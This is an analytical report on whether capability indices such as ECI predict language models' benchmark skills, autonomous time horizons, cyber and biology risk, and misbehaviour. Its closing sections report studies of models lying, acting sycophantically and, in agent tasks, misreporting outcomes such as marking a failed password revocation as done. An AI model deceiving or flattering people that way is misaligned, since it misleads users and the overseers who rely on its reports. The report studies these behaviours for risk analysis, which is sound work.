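The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard covered 4,576 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, when it closed in March 2025. Kearns dropped 181 models with missing results, leaving 4,395, none of which is current now. He used their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, all in multiple-choice form, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they are shuffled.

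The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. After Kearns removed the part that size explained, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation in these models.

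Kearns then ran an ordinary factor analysis with five factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on it. He concludes that this factor is a proxy for size, although size leaves more than half of that variation unexplained.

#### How the model works

The structured capabilities model is a factor analysis with an added equation for each capability:

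capability = w × ln(number of parameters) + residual

The weight w differs between capabilities, so size can improve some more than others. The residual allows two models of the same size to differ.

Kearns also wanted scores to follow a logistic curve, as in IRT, instead of a straight line. His software could not fit that curve directly, so he transformed the scores first. Apart from a shift and a scale for each subtask, the transformation is:

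transformed score = ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

Here c is the score expected from guessing, such as 50% on a subtask with two options. On that subtask, a score of 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 99% becomes 3.89. The gain from 90% to 99% counts for more than the gain from 75% to 90%, which reflects how hard it is to improve near the ceiling.

#### How well it fits

The table compares two models Kearns fitted to the transformed scores, one with the size equation and one without it. CFI and RMSEA measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations. AIC and BIC measure how probable the data are under the model, with a penalty for each parameter.

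| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Shared variance held by the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding model size makes the fit slightly worse on CFI and RMSEA but clearly better on AIC and BIC. AIC fell by 3,295, even though the five extra weights added 10 points to its penalty. A model's size is therefore informative about its capabilities.

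Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, because the factor with 72% of the shared variance disappears in his full model. But the last row of the table shows the same three-factor split without the size equation. The logistic transformation was enough to break up the dominant factor, so the factor's disappearance isn't evidence that it reflected model size. His three factors can also correlate with one another, and those correlations may contain much of a general factor, as they did for Burnell and colleagues.

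The sample also provides less evidence than 4,395 independent models would. Kearns kept every model with complete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, mostly to remove redundant ones.

His most useful finding may be that the three large factors emerge at different model sizes. Simple tasks such as counting objects and working out dates improve first, sarcasm and causal judgement improve later, and tasks that require tracking over several steps improve mostly in the largest models. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference on other tests. Size explained 81% of the variance in scores for memorised facts but about 50% in scores for linguistic competence, and the scores for facts rose twice as fast with size. Larger models can therefore be better at every skill even if those skills improve at different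 sizes and rates.

#### Predictions for held-out subtasks

Kearns also tested whether the capabilities in his model predict new tasks better than the PCA method of Ruan and colleagues. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for size alone.

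The structured model did better than PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One subtask, working out when events took place, makes up 70% of that difference. The significance test also did not account for both methods being evaluated on the same 19 subtasks. A paired test on the published errors is more sensitive and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence that the structured model is better.

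The two methods differ much less from each other than from size alone, which had more than twice the error of PCA and three times that of the structured model. If the general factor were only a proxy for size, scores on other subtasks could not have predicted so much better than size did. The results support the more modest claim that size is a major cause of capability but leaves a large part of the general factor unexplained.

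### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

If the general factor comes from a shared training recipe, it should weaken when developers adopt different recipes. Krakauer argues that this has happened. He grouped his models into four periods and ran a separate PCA on each period's MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval scores.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
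| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, the share peaked when every developer was training bigger versions of much the same model. It fell when they began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or to use tools.

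The last row is very weak evidence because it contains only four models. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, PC1 would explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always lie close to a line or a plane. The observed 64% is barely higher. Krakauer says parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and treats the result as descriptive.

Comparing the two middle periods is more informative. When Krakauer added GPQA to the battery, PC1's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. He argues that the date trend is too small to explain the fall, because the models in each period were released at most about a year apart. But a correlation of 0.7 among seven models has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95, so chance could explain much of the fall. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and scores closer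 to the ceiling lower the correlations even if the underlying abilities haven't changed.

Newer data don't show a continuing decline either. In Zhu's July 2026 snapshot, taken well after reasoning models became common, the PC1 share is still 79.4%. The snapshot covers many more models and uses harder benchmarks, which may be why the general factor looks strong again.

Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A low correlation would be expected under the trend explanation, because MMLU-Pro has scores mainly for recent models, so release dates vary less and do less to raise the correlation. However, only nine models in that comparison have scores on all six benchmarks, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.69.

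He also claims that there are trade-offs beneath the general factor, with models better at one skill tending to be worse at another. After he removed PC1 from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But PC1 is nearly a plain average here, and subtracting the average from five scores leaves residuals that add up to zero. Their correlations must then average about −1/4, whether or not there are trade-offs. MATH and GPQA still had a positive correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval one of 0.53, which suggests two narrower abilities.

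### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

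AI has looked like both worlds at different times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, because training them to predict web text was enough for them to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The trend in the worked example could reflect one ability that improves every year, or a training budget that developers split evenly between five unrelated skills. Both would produce the same correlations, PC1 and loadings, so a larger score matrix of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

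Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view, partly because of the second component in its data. It also notes that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. That spending would be strange if raising one ability improved everything, but it isn't decisive evidence because the specialised data might still improve other skills.

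A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general factor, that would support the deep view. Epoch AI sees two difficulties with this test. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known unusual benchmarks may be a biased selection.

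A training experiment would be more direct. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in mathematics, and test both on programming, law and other subjects outside that training. Suppose that, across past models, a gain of 10 points in mathematics came with a gain of 8 in programming. If the extra training raised the mathematics score by 5 points, it should also raise the programming score by about 4 points in the deep world, but by almost nothing in the contingent world. Burnell and colleagues' comparison of instruction-tuned models with others is only a weak version of this experiment, because the models also differed in other ways.

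Comparing existing models is cheaper, but the models would need to be of similar size and age. Otherwise, even if each skill had to be trained separately, a developer with a bigger budget could be ahead on all of them, and its lead would look like a general ability.

### Prediction without a known cause

A risk analyst may not need to settle this question, because an index can predict well even if it measures no ability. In the worked example, the average of five benchmarks explained 76% of the variance in a sixth, although the benchmarks were related only through release date. The analyst could use that average to forecast the next flagship model's score on the sixth, as long as the trend continued.

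The same average would be useless for comparing two models released in the same month, because its predictions for them would differ only by noise. An index that works well across several years of models may therefore be much worse for deciding which of today's models needs more safeguards. Zhu similarly argues that leaderboards largely rank models by release date when the models come out months apart.

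Prediction also fails when developers change what they train for. Suppose a developer's work adds 60 points a year, spread evenly over six skills, and an index averages five of them. The index and the sixth skill both rise by 10 points a year, and after several years an analyst concludes that they move together. Then the developer doubles its work on the sixth skill, taking the effort evenly from the other five. The sixth skill rises by 20 points that year and the index by only 8, so the analyst's prediction is 12 points too low. If the sixth skill is dangerous, underestimating it is more harmful than overestimating it.

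The opposite error is also possible. If a developer stopped working on the sixth skill and put all its effort into the other five, the index would rise by 12 points even though the sixth skill had not improved.

If one underlying ability drives all the skills, changes in training focus would matter little, because work on any skill would raise the others. But until a developer changes its training, a curve that predicts a skill outside the benchmarks from the general factor would fit equally well if the skills had risen together only because of model size and release date. One check is whether the newest models still fall on a curve fitted to older ones, but this requires measuring the outside skill in the new models.

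## Does the index predict dangerous capabilities?

Testers have measured autonomous work and network attacks in enough models to check whether a capability index predicts these abilities. Biology is harder to check because the relevant ability is how much a model helps a person in a laboratory.

The index may rank models correctly by how dangerous they are but still give a wrong estimate of the size of an ability, such as how long an attack a model can carry out. The hardest thing to predict is when the first model will cross a threshold that calls for new safeguards. If an ability doubles every four months, an estimate of half its true value delays the warning by four months.

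### Autonomy

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each software task, fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

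In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tested whether their index predicts this number. They picked about 60% of the models that METR had measured, at random, and fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon. They then tested the line on the other 40%. In minutes, the line is:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

C_m is the model's capability on the paper's own scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65. For o3, which scores 2.51, the formula gives 108 minutes. This is very close to METR's figure, but the fit may have included o3.

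The index's R-squared on the test models was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA scores alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Six benchmarks beat the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the index. The index therefore had roughly 26 models, about ten of them in the test set. With ten models, a squared correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.96, so the advantage over GPQA could be luck. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. This is surprising for a programming benchmark, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks too.

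Release date would have been a harder baseline than a single benchmark, because METR's horizons and the index have both risen for years.

#### Whether the test is circular

Ho and colleagues' test was not circular, because METR's horizons were not among their 38 benchmarks. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said that METR's results were not yet an input but might become one. METR Time Horizons is now among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for the current index in *Included benchmarks*.

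An index that includes METR's results agrees with METR partly because it contains METR's error. The size of this effect depends on how many other scores a model has. Suppose a model gets lucky on METR's tasks and looks 8 ECI points more able there than it is. The luck raises its index by 2 points if the index rests on four equally weighted scores, and by 0.4 points if it rests on 20. An analyst who repeats the comparison today should first refit the index without METR's results.

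#### Predictions beside later measurements

Models released after the paper's data was collected give a stricter test. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, counting one unit of the paper's scale as 24 ECI points. METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a later METR estimate.

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
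|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3.0 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 6.5 hours | about 12 hours |

The formula underestimates the time horizons of all three models, and those of both Claude models by a factor of about 1.8. METR has changed its task suite since Ho and colleagues fitted the line, and a correction in March 2026 cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so changes in METR's measurements may explain some of the gap. But METR measured a horizon about 50% longer for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5, which has the same index. The second component in Epoch AI's data would predict this difference, since Claude models do better on long practical tasks than their general scores suggest.

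The change from one Claude model to the next fits the line much better. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5, and its horizon is between one and one and a half doublings longer, depending on METR's correction. The slope of the line may therefore apply across model families better than its height does. An analyst with one horizon measurement from a family could use it to shift the line up or down, then estimate the horizon of the family's next model.

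Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 10 hours, and used ECI to estimate the horizon. The formula gives a threshold of about 157.7. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an ECI of 155.0, would have avoided the safeguards, although METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month later with an ECI of 158.6, would have been the first model to exceed the threshold, so the index would have dated the crossing to within about a month but misclassified the model that crossed.

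Long-range forecasts are much less precise. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index to October 2028 and converted the result to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

#### When the measurements run out

METR's tasks may now be too short to check the index for the most capable models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, used a version of the index that Anthropic computes for its own models. The post fitted a line to past time horizons, with an R-squared above 0.99, and used it to predict the horizons of two new models. The predictions for Claude Opus 4.7 were 18.8 hours at a 50% success rate and 2.6 hours at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, they were 40.3 and 5.5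 hours.

The post warned that METR might be unable to confirm the larger numbers, because its longest task takes people 30 hours and very few take more than 16. METR has since measured an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is compatible with both 17 hours and 40. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. The fit is also less impressive than its R-squared suggests, because the consultant read the index values off a plot and the models probably all came from one developer.

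#### Other kinds of autonomous work

METR's time horizon measures performance on software tasks, so predicting it from the index doesn't predict performance on other kinds of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes, but horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were about 50 times shorter as of March 2025. Because the same model can have such different horizons, each kind of work needs its own curve relating the index to the horizon.

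The gap may also close suddenly. METR suggests poor tools as one explanation, since OSWorld attributes 75% of failures on its benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. A 50-fold gap is more than five doublings, or almost two years of progress at one doubling every four months. If better tools closed most of the gap in a single release, the general index might barely move.

Timing is also uncertain when the trend changes. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024, six months after the 90% acceleration in the ECI. If the logarithm of the horizon followed the index exactly, both would have sped up by the same factor at the same time. Epoch AI treats the two results as consistent, which is fair because such dates are noisy. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the agreement may come from a shared measurement problem, because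 researchers build benchmarks in response to existing models.

### Cyberattacks

The general index contains very little about network attacks, since only two of its 59 benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, are clearly cybersecurity tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether this is the start of a faster trend.

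GPT-5.5 was well above the trend in cyber tasks, but its score on the general index was ordinary for its date. Extending the index from GPT-5 at its trend of 14 points a year gives about 160 in late April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and its Pro version scored 161.7, both close to that value.

The relationship between index points and cyber ability has also changed. AISI estimated in November that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, and in February that it doubles every 4.7 months. If the index rises 14 points a year, those estimates imply one doubling for every 9.3 points and every 5.5 points. GPT-5.5 is 8.7 points above GPT-5, so the November estimate would have predicted that task length would grow by a factor of 1.9 between the two models, and the February estimate by a factor of 3. Both forecasts would have been too low.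 Some of the revision may reflect better measurement rather than faster progress, but a forecast based on the old rate would have been wrong either way.

Mythos Preview, the model that exceeded the trend most clearly, has no general ECI. Anthropic restricted access to it, so outsiders probably could not run enough ordinary benchmarks to calculate one. This problem may recur, because developers have the most reason to restrict the models they consider most dangerous.

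#### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index does show the jump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An analyst using the cyber index would have known in June 2026 that a model could be on trend in general capabilities and months ahead in cyber.

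The agreement with AISI is weaker confirmation than it looks, because AISI's tests are among the inputs. Of the 34 individual inputs, six come from AISI. Four of these are sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and two are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. Another 15 inputs are OpenAI's internal ranges, on which only OpenAI's own models have scores.

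The index also omits the result that best separates Mythos Preview from the other models. On AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Epoch AI could not include this result because AISI did not publish the average number of steps completed, which the index needs. Mythos Preview had also nearly saturated two of the index's inputs, Cybench and CyberGym, and most of its lead comes from a few newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

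A more basic limit is that the cyber index cannot show whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability over the long run, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states. This is because the index uses benchmark slopes from a joint fit with one capability per model. Suppose real cyber skill rises by 28 points a year, general ability rises by 14, and each point of cyber skill adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success on a cyber benchmark. The log-odds then rise by 2.8 a year. The joint fit matches this rise to 14 points of capability growth, so it gives the benchmark a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.1. When Epoch AI then estimates cyber ability with that slope, the estimate rises by only 14 points a year, the same as general ability.

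This step does not remove a sudden jump by one model, because the slope is the same for all models. The cyber index can therefore identify an unusual model, but it cannot replace AISI's doubling times, which have their own unit.

#### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

Even "cyber ability" is more than one skill. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The benchmarks in the cyber index mostly measure exploit writing, and Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses.

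The evidence on finding vulnerabilities comes from real use and is much harder to interpret. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic's partners began to use Mythos Preview. But Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to that work, so the increase could be due to more spending as much as to greater ability. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed earlier tools. If an earlier model with the same budget could have found most of the vulnerabilities, models may have crossed the threshold for this skill before anyone measured it.

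#### Rank, size and timing in cyber

The best available hint about rank order comes from CyScenarioBench, a set of attack tasks that a model must complete from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.8, with a general ECI of 157.7, completed 16.6% of runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) and Meta's Muse Spark (152.6) completed none. This order fits the general index, but three models are a very small sample, and the results also follow release order, apart from the two zeros.

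The same scores show why size is difficult to predict. An analyst who had seen only the two zeros could not have told where the curve would start to rise, since a logistic curve that begins to rise at 155 and one that begins at 165 both pass through them. Easier cyber tasks, on which weaker models score above zero, would help locate the rise. Ruan and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to predict performance on hard tasks.

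The evidence counts against using the general index to predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive. It would have placed GPT-5.5 on schedule, but the cyber index put that model about three months ahead of schedule and Mythos Preview about seven months ahead. Those gaps are comparable to the time between successive flagship models from one developer, so a threshold tied to the general index could be triggered a full release too late.

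### Biology

The worry in biology is uplift, which is how much a model increases people's success at a dangerous task. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another only ordinary resources such as web search, then comparing how many people in each group complete the laboratory work. No published study appears to have related a capability index to uplift measured this way, and judging by their names, none of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI is a laboratory test.

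Scores on question-answering tests such as GPQA and WMDP are a limited measure of how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. They are an obvious substitute for measuring that help directly, because almost every model has them and a model that knows no virology can't help much with virology. But these tests give the model a complete question with one correct answer, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask, may leave out the detail that explains a failure, and may be unable to tell a good answer from a wrong one stated confidently.

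Much laboratory work also depends on manual skill. Suppose a procedure has four steps, two limited by knowledge and two by manual skill. A beginner without a model succeeds at each knowledge step half the time and at each manual step 30% of the time, so the whole procedure works in 0.5² × 0.3², or about 2%, of attempts. A model that answers every question perfectly raises the success rate to 100% on the knowledge steps and 9% on the whole procedure, which is the most that better exam performance can achieve.

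The limit on uplift would change if models became good at the practical steps, such as working out from a photograph why a culture failed. These steps depend on vision, which Epoch AI's second component separates from other abilities, and on troubleshooting over several days. A model could improve at both without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. Uplift could then jump while exam scores stayed near their ceiling, much as cyber ability jumped while the general index stayed on trend.

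An exam also doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly but a person with a search engine finds the same answers in an hour, the score is high but the uplift is small. Safeguards may also make a released model refuse questions that it answered in testing. The model's effect on risk depends on both its safeguards and what people can do without it, and an index of benchmark scores doesn't measure either.

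The index might still rank models roughly correctly, since better general models probably give better advice, but this is a guess. Testing whether it predicts when models cross a threshold requires measuring the uplift each model provides, which is expensive. A trial needs about 430 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one. Plotting uplift against the index requires several models with different index values, and a trial of two models far apart on the index would estimate the curve's slope better than a trial of two similar flagships.

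## Does the index predict misbehaviour?

An index that predicts what a model can do may be poor at predicting how often it misbehaves, since even a model too weak for any attack can lie about an everyday task. Researchers have compared capability with sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion back), lying, cheating on tests and harmful actions in simulated workplaces. Some studies find positive correlations and others find negative ones, and equally capable models often misbehave at very different rates.

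### Safety benchmarks and the first principal component

The broadest comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), covers models that are no longer current. It ran PCA on the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and used PC1 as each model's capability score. It then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and the same models' results on safety benchmarks, reversing the safety scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

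| Benchmark | What earns a high score after rescoring | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| ANLI | Answering questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with typos and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |
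| WMDP, computer security | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Jailbreaks, three kinds | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
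| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 (with MMLU accuracy, not PC1) |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks in this data had an average correlation of 0.68, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low.

Scores on knowledge tests correlate strongly with capability. The WMDP correlations are negative only because the rescoring gives a lower safety score to models that know more about weapons. Based on the squared correlations, capability explains 66% to 77% of the variation in how models rank on hazardous knowledge, 45% on sycophancy, 25% on MACHIAVELLI and between 8% and 18% on the jailbreaks.

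More capable models were less safe on the tests of behaviour. For a risk analyst, the size of a correlation matters more than its sign, because −0.67 predicts as well as 0.67. PC1 was therefore a moderately good predictor of sycophancy in these models. More capable models may have been less safe partly because sycophancy takes some skill, since a model has to work out the user's opinion from the prompt before it can repeat it. A weak model may also fail to follow the long instructions in a jailbreak.

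With 26 models, the 95% interval for the sycophancy correlation runs from about −0.84 to −0.38, and for ambiguous BBQ questions from −0.67 to just above zero. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. Analysts usually compare models that are closer in capability. If the spread in capability were half as large, the sycophancy correlation of −0.67 would weaken to about −0.41.

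#### Why the distinction still needs measurement

Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge and propensity could explain the pattern, but they warn against trusting any such distinction without measuring the correlation. Several plausible labels in their data are misleading. People often use TruthfulQA to test honesty, yet its scores follow capability about as closely as scores on an ethics exam do. Jailbreaks and questions designed to fool older models both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but jailbreak scores correlate negatively with capability, while scores on the questions correlate at 0.82. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation is 0.77 when the question contains enough information to answer it and −0.37 when it doesn't.

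The choice of formula can have the same effect. Suppose model A is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also includes a term that equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) when confidence is constant. That term is 0.05 for A and 0.24 for B, so B looks about five times worse calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

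An analyst who wants to use an index to predict a new kind of misbehaviour therefore has to measure it in a range of models first, as with network intrusion. The test's name isn't enough to tell whether the misbehaviour will rise or fall as the index increases.

### Lying and sycophancy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being wrong. The researchers first put a model in a situation, such as drafting a press release, that rewards a false statement about some fact. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat its consistent answer as its belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

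Across 27 models from five developers, none of them current, accuracy rose with training compute, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Honesty fell, with a correlation of −0.60 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.80 to −0.28. Training compute is not a capability index, but the two ranked base models almost identically in the *Safetywashing* data, with a correlation of 0.97.

Lie rates for ten well-known models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. GPT-4.5 lied in 44% of cases, almost the same rate as OpenAI's older and less capable GPT-4o (45%). Ren, Agarwal and colleagues attribute differences in honesty more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to the capabilities that models gain from pre-training.

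Some of the fall in honesty as compute increases may come from the scoring. If a model gives inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, it has no belief to contradict, and the benchmark does not count its statement as a lie. Suppose two models each lie half of the time when they have a belief, but the weaker one has a belief about 60% of the facts and the stronger one about 90%. Their measured lie rates would be 30% and 45%, and the stronger model would score as less honest only because it has beliefs about more of the facts.

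Studies disagree on whether sycophancy rises or falls with capability. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small open models rate how well an image matched a description of a fantasy character, and counted ratings that the image did not justify as sycophancy. The sycophancy rate fell steeply as the number of parameters rose (correlation −0.96). This is the opposite of the 2024 result, but the p-value implies that only about six models were tested, and larger models may interpret images more accurately.

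*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models under pressure from false claims. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up correct answers 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1. The lower rate is not good evidence that GPT-4.1 resists pressure better, because a model can look resistant on this kind of test if it was too ready to agree from the start. Before any pressure, GPT-4.1 had a 92.5% bias towards accepting statements as true, which left it little room to agree more.

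Results are also mixed when prompts offer no reason to lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. Its deceptive behaviour score is the chance that a model answers the long question wrongly and then answers a shorter question about the same missing link correctly. The scores were mostly lower for larger and newer models, with some exceptions. GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on a second measure, which records whether a model's errors lean in one direction.

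The way the behaviour score is calculated makes it rise and then fall as models become more capable. A very weak model that guesses on both questions scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A better model that gets the long question wrong 90% of the time and the short one right 90% of the time scores 81%. A strong model that is right on almost everything scores close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that weaker models' scores fell on the hardest questions, where the models resorted to guessing. They acknowledge that a high behaviour score alone could come from lack of ability, so they also require the errors to lean one way. Even so, any relationship between this score and a capability index would exist partly because both measure ability.

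### Deception by current agents

The best evidence on current models comes from *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 1,532 tasks in 28 professional settings, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. The tasks cover tool use, coding, and long workflows in which new facts arrive partway through. Each task has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict of goals. In one tool-use task, an agent tries to revoke a leaked password, the operation fails, and the instructions urge the agent to mark the ticket as completed.

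The researchers counted an agent as deceptive only if it had seen the truth and then misreported it in a way that could mislead the recipient. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 judged the transcripts and agreed with human annotators in 97 of 100 checked cases. The table gives the deception rate for the neutral version first, then for the version with an inducement.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long workflows |
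|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% / 78% | 7% / 44% | 51% / 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% / 81% | 4% / 22% | 22% / 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5% / 46% | 11% / 27% | 6% / 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% / 37% | 2% / 32% | 2% / 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% / 67% | 13% / 28% | 55% / 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% / 36% | 22% / 68% | 53% / 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% / 36% | 20% / 64% | 58% / 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% / 55% | 5% / 40% | 3% / 100% |
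| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% / 27% | 2% / 11% | 33% / 94% |

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with scores on a public benchmark for each kind of task. In tool use, more capable models tended to deceive less when induced, but coding showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. In long workflows, most models had rates close to 100%, too similar to show a relationship with capability. The study used three separate task benchmarks instead of a general index and did not report correlation coefficients.

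The general index does no better on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which have the closest ECI values in the table (161.1 and 161.6). Their deception rates are nearly identical in tool use with an inducement, but in neutral long workflows they are 1.5% and 58.3% respectively. Any curve that depends on the index alone gives both models almost the same rate, so it must miss at least one of the long-workflow rates by about 28 points, however many models are used to fit it.

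For some models, the developer predicted misbehaviour better than the index did. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 differ by at most 5.2 points on any of the six rates, although Opus is more capable. But the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 does not match them, and GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 85% of induced long workflows, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst therefore can't safely assume that a new model will behave like the previous one in its family.

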